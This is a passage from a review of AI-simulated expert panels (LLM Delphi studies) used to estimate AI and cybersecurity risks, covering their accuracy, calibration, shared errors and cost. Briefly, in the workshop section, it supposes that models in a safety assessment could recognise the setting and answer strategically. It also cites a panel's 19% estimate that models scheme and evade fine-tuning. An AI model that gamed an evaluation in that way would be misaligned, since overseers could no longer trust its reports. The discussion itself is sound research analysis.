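F⁽⁰⁾ is empty because there is no summary yet in the first round. For each of the k panelists, the program sends the model the question, the evidence and a persona, and the model returns an estimate with a written rationale. The program then gives all the answers to a model acting as facilitator, which summarises the spread of the estimates, the main arguments for higher and lower values, and the points of agreement and disagreement, without identifying who gave which answer. Each panelist receives this summary and revises its answer. After the last round, the program combines the final estimates. Lorenz and Fritz use the mean for single numbers, the median when a few answers are much higher than the rest, and an equally weighted version of Cooke's model when panelists give low, middle and high values.

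For cybersecurity questions, the five personas are a defensive specialist, a malware reverse engineer, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. With five panelists and two rounds, each question takes ten calls to the model for estimates and one for the summary.

In the formula, M, Q and E are the same for every panelist, so their first answers can differ only because of the persona and the random variation in the model's output. A human intelligence analyst may remember cases that nobody ever wrote about, whereas a simulated analyst draws on a job description and what the model learned in training.

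### Two panels from early 2025

In *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (February 2025), Francesco Bertolotti and Luca Mari used simulated panels to explore the future of generative AI. To create the panelists, they gave GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model, randomly drawn nationalities, degrees and careers. Bertolotti and Mari wrote the first open questions. A model acting as organiser turned the panelists' answers into questions to be rated from 1 to 5, then used the ratings to write new open questions. A filter removed nearly identical questions. The process ran for five rounds.

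Bertolotti and Mari ran the study 12 times, three times for each combination of panel size and number of answers. The panels produced themes and scenarios but no probabilities or dates. In some scenarios, rival countries develop separate AI systems behind "digital iron curtains", or talented "AI refugees" move to places with better funding. Other suggestions included AI embassies and special trade zones. Geopolitics and international collaboration came up in all 12 runs, and economic inequality in 11.

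Bertolotti and Mari checked only whether repeated runs raised the same themes. This can't show that the themes are important or the scenarios likely, because the repeats used the same model and the same opening questions. Geopolitics or inequality always came up first, and they couldn't tell whether this was due to their questions or to the model. The count of themes is also uncertain, because their table marks regulation as absent from two runs, but their text describes proposals about regulation from both. They also acknowledge that the model's training data ended in October 2023, more than a year before the study, which is a serious handicap in a field that changes this quickly.

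A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Developers need to know how likely each part of the argument is to be true. To estimate these probabilities, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) used a panel of 50 GPT-4o-mini "experts" with 40 different roles, such as macroeconomist and technology futurist.

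In the first test, the panel answered 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All had resolved and had appeared after the model's training data ended. The panel answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below ten percentage points.

On these questions, the simulated panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on Metaculus. Barrett and colleagues point out that the humans had an advantage, because they could use up to several months of news that the model had never seen. However, the panel's probabilities were less extreme, and calibration doesn't measure how well forecasters tell likely events from unlikely ones.

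A badly calibrated forecaster can make better forecasts than a well-calibrated one. Someone who gives an 80% probability to every event that happens and 20% to every event that doesn't is badly calibrated, but has an excellent Brier score of 0.04. Better calibration alone therefore doesn't show that the simulated panel made better forecasts.

The panel's method of combining answers is also doubtful. It gave most weight to the panelists whose estimates varied least between rounds. If one panelist answers 60%, 61% and 62%, and another answers 40%, 50% and 60%, their standard deviations are one and ten points, so the first gets ten times the weight. In a human panel, this might favour people who know more, since Rowe and Wright found that the more accurate panelists changed their answers less. But when all the panelists are the same model, one may be steadier only by chance.

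Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight possible flaws in a safety case for AI and cyberattacks. The panel gave a 71% probability to "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring" and 66% to "Evaluators may bias tasks under pressure". Seven of the eight answers fell between 62% and 73%. The eighth was 19%, for the possibility that models scheme and get around fine-tuning (extra training meant to bring out their abilities).

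The researchers report no outside check on these eight numbers. They ran the panel ten times and found standard deviations of four to seven points, which they see as a benefit of the method, but consistent answers can still be wrong. The statements are also vague. For example, it is almost certain that evaluators *may* bias their tasks, so it isn't clear what the 66% for that statement measures.

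A safety case would need much greater precision. Barrett and colleagues calculate that if a small part of the argument has seven independent components that must all hold, each needs a probability of 99.3% to give 95% confidence in that part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). At 97% each, confidence would fall to 81%. A method whose answers vary by several percentage points between runs would have difficulty distinguishing 97% from 99.3%.

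### How well do language models forecast events?

Lorenz and Fritz cite two other tests on resolved events, both from 2024, in which language models approached the accuracy of human crowds. In one, the models retrieved relevant information before answering, and in the other the researchers combined the forecasts of several models.

Those models and GPT-4o-mini are now several generations old, so the results don't show what current models can do. Jackson and colleagues write that language models may match or even exceed human forecasters in some contexts. They note that ForecastBench, which compares people and AI systems on forecasting questions, hasn't yet covered the specialised technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

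Good forecasts of elections or share prices would not settle whether language models can replace experts in forecasting AI. Forecasters can learn from thousands of past elections and trading days, but they have no past cases of AI that can do most human work.

### Predicting a missing test score

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels on three cybersecurity benchmarks whose scores they already knew. They hid one score at a time and asked five personas to estimate it from the remaining scores and descriptions of the AI systems. Two of the benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, also appear in SaferAI's studies. The third, CyberGym, asks AI systems to demonstrate how attackers could exploit 1,507 software flaws.

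Each cell in the table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern, followed by the mean absolute error in percentage points.

| Model playing the panel | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.97; 5.7 | 0.97; 4.5 | 0.91; 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.95; 6.1 | 0.98; 4.9 | 0.93; 4.9 |
| GLM-5 | 0.96; 6.3 | 0.97; 4.2 | 0.94; 5.0 |
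| Kimi K2.5 | 0.96; 5.9 | 0.98; 4.0 | 0.92; 5.8 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 0.94; 7.3 | 0.74; 10.8 | 0.86; 6.0 |
| Average of the other scores (error only) | 12.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 |

GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the two frontier models in the test, had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 and errors of 4.5 to 6.1 points. Those errors are about a quarter to half as large as the errors from guessing the average of the other scores. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, did about as well. Llama-4 Maverick, the only one of the five without extended reasoning, did clearly worse on Cybench.

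The frontier panels were also well calibrated. When the researchers grouped predictions of similar size, the average prediction in a group differed from the average result by 1.6 to 4.1 points overall. Chance could explain gaps of that size on BountyBench and Cybench, which have 40 tasks each, but not on CyberGym, where a perfectly calibrated panel would almost always have been within 0.6 points. The panelists' ranges were less reliable, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

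These are good results, but differences between types of task inflate the BountyBench correlations. BountyBench scores systems separately on detecting, exploiting and patching software flaws. No system detected more than 12.5% of the flaws, but some patched 90%. A forecaster who knows only that patching is much easier than detection can therefore get a high correlation. Using the average for each type of task as the forecast gave a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the panels' average correlation was 0.71.

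The averages are also an easy baseline to beat, because they don't depend on which system's score is missing. One simulated panelist reasoned that a model was weaker than one that scored 60%, probably weaker than one that scored 38%, and clearly stronger than one that scored 22.5%, so it should score about 30%. This reasoning is sensible, but a simple rule, such as taking the midpoint between the scores of a company's previous model and its next one, uses some of the same information and would have been a harder test for the panels.

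A missing score usually lies between scores the panel can see. If a company's first and third models scored 20% and 40%, a guess of 30% for the second is probably within ten points. If the first three scored 20%, 30% and 40%, the fourth could score 45% or 90%. People forecasting AI mostly face the second kind of question. On CyberGym, the panels' predictions were furthest off for a system that had beaten every system they were shown.

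The test also had only one round, so the panelists never saw a summary or revised their answers. The correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 therefore come from a survey of five personas and don't show whether the Delphi procedure helps. In SaferAI's ransomware study, Murray and colleagues tried a second round with simulated experts, found that it didn't significantly change the quality of the estimates, and went back to one round.

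### Did the panels use the evidence or remember the answers?

Lorenz and Fritz argue that a reliable panel's estimates must get worse when someone takes away relevant evidence. They repeated the test after hiding the names and descriptions of the AI systems, the description of the benchmark, or both. The correlations here compare systems on the same type of task:

| | Everything hidden | Everything shown |
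|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Cybench | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| CyberGym | −0.40 | 0.92 |

Panels that know nothing about the systems will tend to get negative numbers, so these results don't mean that the panels had learned the ranking backwards. Suppose three systems score 10%, 20% and 60%. If you hide each score in turn and guess the average of the other two, your guesses are 40%, 35% and 15%, so you give the weakest system the highest guess.

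The panels passed this test, but nearly all the improvement came from learning which AI system was which. The benchmark's description alone made hardly any difference. The panels were therefore mostly using knowledge of how capable each system was, which is useful for filling a gap in a table but isn't available for a model that doesn't exist yet.

Another explanation is that the models had memorised the scores. BountyBench and CyberGym came out after both frontier models' training data ended, but an early version of Cybench came out before. Lorenz and Fritz therefore asked the two models to state the Cybench scores without seeing any other results. GPT-5.1 missed by 18.9 points on average and Claude Opus 4.1 by 13.4, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 in the panels. They also measured the panels' errors on only the systems whose scores appeared after the models' training data ended. The errors rose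 to 5.3 and 6.7 points, and both increases were small enough to be due to chance. With only 11 such systems for one model and eight for the other, this test could have missed a moderate effect of memory, but memory clearly can't explain most of the accuracy.

However, the descriptions may have given away part of the answer. A program generated them from published documents, and some refer to results. The description of Claude 4 Opus for Cybench includes the phrase "Higher success rate suggests substantially improved autonomous cybersecurity reasoning". If the prompt included this phrase when the panelists estimated Claude 4 Opus's own score, it indicated that the score was higher than those of earlier models. That would make the score easier to estimate, even though the phrase doesn't give the number. Neither memorisation check would reveal this problem, because the hint would come from the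 prompt and not the training data.

### Do simulated panels agree with human ones?

Lorenz and Fritz also had GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 repeat three human studies, this time with two rounds. In the first, SaferAI's small study of malicious software, the two human groups differed by 16.6 points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from group A by only 5.0 points, and the Claude Opus 4.1 panel by 12.8 points, with mostly higher estimates.

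The GPT-5.1 panel's 5.0-point distance from group A is less impressive given that group A was 16.6 points from group B. The panel must therefore have been at least 11.6 points from group B. Had SaferAI recruited only the people in group B, the same simulated panel would have looked like a poor substitute for experts. Both groups were tiny, and nobody knows which was right.

People and models differed most on the third task. The human groups gave the criminals a 30% to 39% chance of success with a model that could solve it, while the simulated panels gave them 51% to 61%. The simulated panels may have missed what the human experts had noticed, that teams took a long time over this task even though it wasn't especially difficult technically.

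In the ransomware study, the simulated panels' probabilities were close to those of the nine human experts, but their estimates of quantities were not. An ambiguous worksheet led most simulated panelists to start from the wrong ransom figure, and clearer wording fixed that. The disagreement about the number of attacks is harder to fix. These are the median answers for the most capable AI in the study, with the product of the two quantities in the last row:

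| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Multiplying medians is only approximate, but the Claude Opus 4.1 panel's answers imply about 13 times as many attempts as the human experts' answers and about 19 times as many as the GPT-5.1 panel's. A government planning its police budget would get very different answers from the two AI panels.

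The panelists' written reasons don't explain the gap. Both simulated panels mentioned the same limits on the number of attacks, such as law enforcement and a crowded criminal market. Lorenz and Fritz had another language model sort 1,862 human and simulated rationales by 11 patterns of reasoning. After they accounted for the question and the panel, these patterns explained only about another 2% of the variation in how much panelists thought AI would change each quantity. A human facilitator who read both sets of rationales would find sensible arguments in each, but little to explain why one panel's number was six times the other's.

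The third study was about how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. For 2050, under strong warming, the human median was 120 millimetres, and the medians of both simulated panels were about 65. For 2300, the GPT-5.1 panel's median was still about half the human median, while the Claude Opus 4.1 panel's had caught up, and the two simulated medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Lorenz and Fritz describe the simulated panels as tracking the human medians in the near term and diverging later. That is true of the gap in millimetres, but the simulated medians were only about half the human median even for 2050, the nearest date.

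The original sea-level study came out in 2019, so its results may have been in the models' training data, but the models don't seem to have reproduced them.

### SaferAI's own comparison

Murray and colleagues had already compared human experts with simulated ones in their ransomware study, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five personas. (Mario Fritz worked on both this study and *Scalable Delphi*.) The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, and in some cases the human experts' estimate of how much AI would increase total damage was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

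Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more cautious than people about how much AI would help criminals, whereas Claude Opus 4.1 expected far more attacks than people did. The two studies used different prompts and numbers of rounds, so the difference may not be due entirely to the models. Any conclusion that simulated panels generally estimate too low or too high probably applies only to one particular setup.

The simulated experts' estimates of AI's effect also sometimes fell as the tasks got harder, which should never happen. Murray and colleagues suggest that the models' estimates may have reflected how relevant a task was to the attack, or may have matched its difficulty better than the researchers' ranking did. The human experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have prompted them to keep their answers consistent.

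The results implied that current AI would reduce the expected damage in two of the eight scenarios that relied on simulated experts alone: espionage by the most capable attackers and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts mentioned in their rationales that AI tools could mislead or hinder attackers. But part of the reduction came from how the calculation treated the experts' ranges.

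For quantities such as damage, the calculation uses a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. Suppose that without AI the damage from an attack is most likely $2 million, but could be anything from $1 million to $40 million. The mean is (1 + 8 + 40) / 6, or about $8.2 million. Now suppose a simulated expert thinks AI raises the most likely damage to $2.2 million, but gives a range of only $1 million to $5 million. The mean becomes (1 + 8.8 + 5) / 6, or about $2.5 million. The expert's best guess has risen by 10%, but the expected damage has fallen by 70%, because the new range leaves out the rare disasters. (These figures are invented.)

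One human specialist reviewed all the simulated estimates for implausible values. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues also describe four tests of whether the simulated experts could predict how long a task takes people from its description, whether their risk estimates rose with task difficulty, whether the estimates responded sensibly to stronger attackers and defenders, and how the trends compared with those of human groups. Only the first test has known answers. According to Jackson and colleagues, this work showed that simulated experts can give coherent estimates that point in a plausible direction, but not that the estimates are accurate.

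A simulated panel's agreement with human experts wouldn't prove that the panel is accurate either. The LEAP experts' forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was far too low, and a simulated panel that reproduced it would have been just as wrong.

### When nobody can check the answer

Lorenz and Fritz accept that none of their tests can finally prove the estimates right, but argue that this is unavoidable for the quantities they estimate and applies to human experts too. The chance that a certain type of attacker succeeds against a certain defence is a rate under stated assumptions, and a single successful attack is consistent with a true rate of 5% or 50%. They therefore check for failures they would expect from a bad method, such as ignoring evidence or wrongly estimating scores that are already known, and treat agreement with people as supporting evidence.

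This is a fair reply for a single attack, but a series of similar attacks would begin to reveal the rate. If one attack in 20 succeeds, a true rate of 5% would produce that result about 38% of the time, and a true rate of 50% only about once in 50,000. In practice, AI models and defences may change before 20 attacks have taken place under the same conditions.

The reply doesn't cover most forecasts about AI, though. If a simulated panel forecasts whether a model will reach a given score by the end of 2030, researchers can later compare the forecast with the result. Lorenz and Fritz recommend the method for estimating specified quantities in a risk model from a supplied set of evidence. That description fits estimating a missing Cybench score well, but it doesn't fit predicting the year of AGI, because the experts disagree about which evidence belongs in the briefing.

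### What risk modellers think

Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed who should supply the numbers for models of AI risk. The participants thought human specialists would give the most valid estimates, but said few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity well enough. Some thought superforecasters could partly fill the gap, though others doubted this would work for very technical questions.

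Some participants were uneasy about simulated experts because the method is new and has little evidence behind it. Participants also strongly wanted to find out whether it works, since human experts are scarce and expensive. Wanting to find out is reasonable, but several people who wrote the workshop paper have a stake in the answer because they also worked on SaferAI's simulated panels.

The paper raises two further problems that more accurate models might not solve. The first is circularity, because the models that estimate the risk are built in the same way as the models that may cause it. As models become more capable and better at recognising when they are part of a safety assessment, their answers could become biased or even strategic. For example, the GPT-4o-mini panel gave scheming models a probability of 19%, by far the lowest of its eight estimates. Nothing suggests that this answer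 was strategic, and it may well be right. But a developer would struggle to use such an estimate to reassure a regulator that its models don't scheme, because the estimate came from another language model.

The second problem is legitimacy. Policymakers may trust human experts more than a simulated panel, even if the panel's forecasts are better. A regulator who delays a product on the advice of human specialists can ask them to explain that advice to a parliamentary committee, and can replace any who turn out to have a conflict of interest. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining simulated estimates with human oversight, which would leave a person responsible for the final forecast.

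## Do simulated panels share the same errors?

Barrett and colleagues' panel for assessing safety cases had 50 members with 40 roles, but GPT-4o-mini supplied every answer. If its training data contained a false claim about cyberattacks, the macroeconomist and the technology futurist could both have repeated it, and averaging their answers would not have removed the error.

The evidence suggests that simulated panelists share errors much more than human forecasters do. Changing the persona affects an estimate less than changing the base model does, and feedback between rounds removes most of the variety that personas add.

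### How many experts are fifty personas worth?

The earlier formula for the variance of an average implies that n panelists whose errors have correlation r are equivalent to 1/(r + (1 − r)/n) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.9, fifty panelists are equivalent to 1/(0.9 + 0.1/50), or about 1.1. The 0.9 is an illustration, not a measurement from any of these panels.

| Correlation between errors | Five panelists are worth | Fifty panelists are worth |
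|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it hardly changed when Spiro left out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. For human forecasters, Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 from other research. Personas on a single model probably have more in common than these three models from different companies, so the correlation between the personas' errors may well be above 0.77.

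Some of this correlation would exist even if the models made no mistakes. If two perfect forecasters both give a 70% chance to an event that doesn't happen, they both miss by 70 points. Bad luck doesn't explain all of it, because the Metaculus community had a better Brier score on these questions (0.084) than the best of the three models (0.161). But the community could read the news, while the models had only their training data and a description of the question.

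A lack of recent news is a serious problem for forecasts about AI. GPT-5.1's training data ended in September 2024, so without a briefing, fifty GPT-5.1 personas would all lack information about models released since then.

### What a persona changes

Lorenz and Fritz compared the effects of personas and base models on the questions from SaferAI's ransomware study. These are the average differences between estimates, in percentage points:

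| | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas, same model | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Same persona, different models | 4.8 | 4.4 |

After one summary from the facilitator, the difference between personas fell by about four-fifths. The difference between models barely changed, partly because the GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 panels never saw each other's answers. By the final round, panelists within a panel were only half a point apart, so someone who read only one panel's results might not suspect that using another model would have changed the answer by more than four points.

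In another test, Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's small study of malicious software, replacing the five simulated security specialists with five identical superforecasters. The panels' estimates changed by an average of 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.1. The two human groups in that study had differed by 16.6 points. Giving simulated panelists detailed careers therefore seems to add little, at least on these questions.

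People also move towards the group after feedback, but they start further apart than simulated panelists do. On Lorenz and Fritz's measure of spread within a panel, the human experts fell from 0.73 to 0.55, the Claude Opus 4.1 panel from 0.49 to 0.19 and the GPT-5.1 panel from 0.10 to 0.08. The GPT-5.1 panelists began with about a seventh of the human spread, so they had little disagreement to reduce.

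About half of the simulated panelists' rationales also mentioned the panel's average or other feedback, compared with 0.6% of the human ones. Because there was no feedback to mention in the first round, nearly all of the simulated second-round rationales must have mentioned it. Sackman suspected that human panelists followed the median without admitting it. The simulated panelists' open references to the feedback at least make conformity easier to detect.

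Individual panelists' ranges were also often too narrow, containing the true benchmark score in only 39% to 80% of cases. Lorenz and Fritz asked for plausible ranges without specifying a probability, so there is no exact share of scores they should have contained, but ranges that miss this often are a poor basis for a safety margin.

Murray and colleagues found the same narrowness with a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose five personas varied less than the nine human experts in the ransomware study. The human experts were also less certain about total damage when the question involved more capable AI, which makes sense because nobody has seen criminals use such systems. The personas' uncertainty was similar at every capability level, though lowest for current AI.

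The personas' risk estimates sometimes fell as the AI became more capable. The personas probably also shared the cause of this error, since averaging would have cancelled out most independent errors.

### How eight of ten panelists misread a ransom

One question in the ransomware study asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000. A panelist could start from $550,000, the average among victims who pay, or from 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000, the average among all victims. The study's organisers intended the first reading, and the human panel used it throughout.

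In each simulated panel, four of the five panelists started from $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz then stated explicitly that the question meant victims who pay, and ran it again. These are the first-round estimates for the least capable AI in the study, in thousands of dollars:

| Persona | GPT-5.1, original | Opus 4.1, original | GPT-5.1, clearer | Opus 4.1, clearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive specialist | 560 | 575 | 550 | 565 |
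| Malware reverse engineer | 180 | 175 | 575 | 575 |
| AI security researcher | 180 | 180 | 550 | 580 |
| Intelligence analyst | 171 | 170 | 575 | 575 |
| Compliance officer | 180 | 170 | 575 | 560 |

The lower reading was reasonable, since the question referred to all successful attacks and $165,000 fits that wording at least as well as $550,000 does. But nobody reading the final estimates could have seen that the panelists had answered a different question.

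Feedback then made the Claude Opus 4.1 panel worse. The facilitator reported a minimum of $170,000, a mean of $254,000 and a maximum of $575,000, and said that one expert was notably higher. That expert, the defensive specialist, was the only one with the intended reading. It became a swinger, in Dalkey's terms, when it cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, saying it had been "an outlier on the high side". If the other four were holdouts and kept their wrong first answers, the mean fell to $194,000, even further from $550,000.

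The defensive specialist on the GPT-5.1 panel kept its estimate and suggested, correctly, that the others had mixed the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. At least one other panelist had written out the multiplication in its rationale. The Claude Opus 4.1 panelists had done the same multiplication in their reasoning traces, the working that a model produces before its answer. But in their rationales they mentioned only things like slightly better identification of valuable data, so the facilitator couldn't pass the multiplication on.

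Clearer wording brought all ten estimates within 6% of $550,000. The panels still differed on the most capable AI, for which Claude Opus 4.1's median was $1 million, compared with $700,000 for GPT-5.1 and $750,000 in the human panel's first round.

Using base models from two companies would not have exposed the misreading, because their original medians were almost the same, at $180,000 and $175,000. Lorenz and Fritz had a human panel to compare them with, but in a study that relies on simulated experts alone, the same error could easily have gone into the damage estimate.

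### Can language models correct one another?

Panelists who make different errors may be able to correct each other by comparing reasons. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested this with 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus forecasting tournament for AI systems. Three language models first answered each question separately. Each model then saw all three forecasts with their reasoning and revised its own. The researchers took the group's median before and after this revision. The process is close to a two-round Delphi without a facilitator's summary.

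Some groups consisted of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others consisted of three copies of one of these models. Every member received the same three pieces of background information in half the tests, and each received a different piece in the other half.

The researchers scored the groups by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a group gave to what happened. Lower scores are better, and a group that answered 50% to every question would score 0.693.

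| Group | Information | Before | After | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

Copies of one model did not improve and may have become slightly worse. Different models with shared information improved by 0.020, or about 4%. This small gain is roughly equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the true outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%.

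It is also uncertain, because the researchers ran four tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and the usual correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. However, with shared information, the change for different models differed from the change for copies by 0.040, about two and a half standard errors if the two sets of changes are treated as independent. This difference is better evidence that mixing models matters than either change alone.

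Mixing models seems to have helped even before deliberation. With shared information, different models started at 0.501 and copies of one model at 0.525, a larger gap than the gain from deliberation. An organiser who can run only one round would therefore probably get most of the benefit by asking several different models and combining their answers.

### Which way do the models lean?

Spiro's three models all overestimated the probability of "yes", on average by 11.8 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7.1 for Claude Sonnet and 14.0 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Lorenz and Fritz also describe GPT-4's ratings in Mueller and colleagues' office study as positively biased.

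A lean towards "yes" may mean that models overestimate change, or that they tend to answer "yes" to any statement. Organisers could check by asking each question in both positive and negative form. If a panel gives a 60% chance that AI will pass some test by 2030 and a 55% chance that it won't, the answers add up to 115%, so at least some of the lean comes from the wording.

On technology questions, the models' probabilities were 24.9 percentage points too high on average. Human forecasters on Metaculus were 25.0 points too high on such questions before ChatGPT's release. Spiro found a correlation of 0.87 between the biases of models and people across five subject areas. He concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training data.

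This is plausible, but the technology figure is based on 16 questions and the correlation on five subjects. It also doesn't justify lowering every simulated forecast about AI. Participants in the Persuasion Tournament gave far too low a probability to the scores AI reached on mathematics tests, so models that copied human opinion could forecast too high or too low depending on the question.

A panel forecasting AI might also lean towards the published views of AI developers, who have reasons to promise rapid progress, or of commentators who write about hype and danger. None of the studies described here tested this. Even *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, whose simulated panels discussed AI's future, didn't compare the panels' answers with published views.

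Researchers could test whether a model leans toward one group's views by collecting dated forecasts from AI company staff, academic critics and journalists, asking the model the same questions without a persona, and measuring whose answers its own are closest to. They would need questions that have since resolved, because a model that agrees with company staff may be biased or simply right. They would also need to repeat the test with several models, since each company chooses its own training data.

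### Human panels share errors too

Human forecasters also share errors. In the table at the start of this section, fifty human forecasters with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 are equivalent to only about three to eight independent ones. The LEAP experts as a group underestimated the LiveCodeBench Pro score, and RAND's automation panel was collectively wrong about the IQ test.

Teams of professional modellers also make correlated errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined forecasts of US COVID-19 cases that combined 28 models. Averaging the models improved accuracy by 34%, whereas the paper calculates a 97% improvement for unbiased models with independent errors. The usual square-root rule suggests a lower ceiling of about 81% (1 − 1/√28), still far above the actual gain. In one analysis of 58 models, a cluster of 14 had an average correlation of 0.86, about as high as the highest Spiro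 found among language models.

Human panels still have the advantage that organisers can recruit people who disagree. The gap between the estimates from SaferAI's two small groups showed how uncertain those estimates were. Five personas run on one model would probably have given a single answer, making the estimate look more precise than it was.

### Would more base models help?

The obvious remedy is to use several base models. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at Mantic, a forecasting company, tried to find the best mix. They scored 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models, using 113 questions. The best mix had two forecasts from a model that Mantic had trained for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

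Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, but leaving it out lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where answering 50% to every question earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other.

Aitchison and colleagues also report that the best team never takes all its forecasts from one model, but this follows from their rule that no model could supply more than three of the five. They chose and scored the best team on the same questions, which tends to exaggerate its advantage, and gave no confidence intervals. The result for Grok 4 is a reasonable hint about what to look for in an extra panelist, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

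Adding models indiscriminately can make a panel's answers worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. These were exam-style questions, not forecasts, but an equally weighted vote in a forecasting panel could fail for the same reason.

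One way to avoid this is to weight the models by their past performance. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models about 254 questions from a prediction market. He used the 160 older questions to train two programs to combine the models' answers, then tested the programs on the 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended. Both programs did better than any single model and better than simple averages. A plain weighted combination did about as well as a neural network.

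Douven defines diversity as weakly correlated errors, not as a wide spread of estimates. A model that adds random numbers to its answers would widen the spread without contributing any information. His approach resembles Cooke's classical model and has the same shortage of suitable test questions for long-range forecasts about AI.

The benefit of mixing models may also shrink as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to share errors, as were models from the same developer or with the same architecture. An organiser who picks the three highest-scoring models may therefore get three panelists that tend to make the same errors.

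### Keeping the first answers and varying the evidence

Organisers can also publish the first-round answers. Lorenz and Fritz consider the first-round spread and the disagreement between base models better signs of uncertainty than the final spread. In the ransom case, publishing the first round would have preserved the $575,000 estimate that feedback later lowered, and a reader might have asked why it was three times the others. Stopping rules should also not rely on agreement among personas, because copies of one model can agree without resolving anything.

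According to Lorenz and Fritz, even the first-round spread shows only which questions a panel disagrees about most, not how large the uncertainty is. A small spread on a question about AGI could just mean that the model learned one popular argument very well.

A third remedy is to give panelists different evidence, so that they have different reasons for their answers. Schneider and Schramm tested this with divided-information groups, but the information itself made no significant difference to the first forecasts. This doesn't show that varied evidence is useless. A language model had condensed the information from Metaculus comments and may have left out whatever was useful. The estimates are also imprecise. For the groups of different models, the 95% interval for the effect of full information on log loss runs from an improvement of about 0.11 to a deterioration of about 0.04.

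New evidence can change a simulated panel's forecasts. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the sea-level study with a few years of later observations, which showed ice loss within a millimetre of its earlier trend. GPT-5.1's median for 2300 under strong warming fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that a change of this size is right. Because every panelist received the same observations, a misleading one would have shifted all of them together.

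Forecasts about AI would probably gain most from evidence the models have never read, such as a laboratory's unpublished results or a grid operator's waiting list. If the organisers put this evidence in the common briefing, every simulated panelist can use it, but they will all repeat any mistake it contains. Giving it to only some panelists would show how much the forecast depends on it.

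## What do AI-assisted versions save in time and money?

A simulated panel can produce 50 estimates in about 11 minutes for between $11 and $76, while a three-round human Delphi study usually takes at least three or four months. The real saving is smaller because those costs exclude most of the human work, such as preparing the evidence and checking the answers. The main trials of hybrid panels didn't measure whether the panels saved time or money.

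### What a human panel costs

Theodore Gordon, who co-wrote RAND's 1964 forecasting study, estimates in a guide for the Millennium Project that one Delphi round can easily take three weeks. He estimates that a three-round study takes three to four months or more, including preparation and analysis. Nello and colleagues cite a review of health research in which Delphi rounds often took two to six months.

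Organisers spend much of this time waiting for replies. *Delphi survey*, a practical guide from the British charity Involve, recommends giving busy participants weeks or even a month for each round, and warns that reminding them takes a lot of staff time. A real-time Delphi removes the wait between rounds without AI, but the organisers still have to wait for people to log in.

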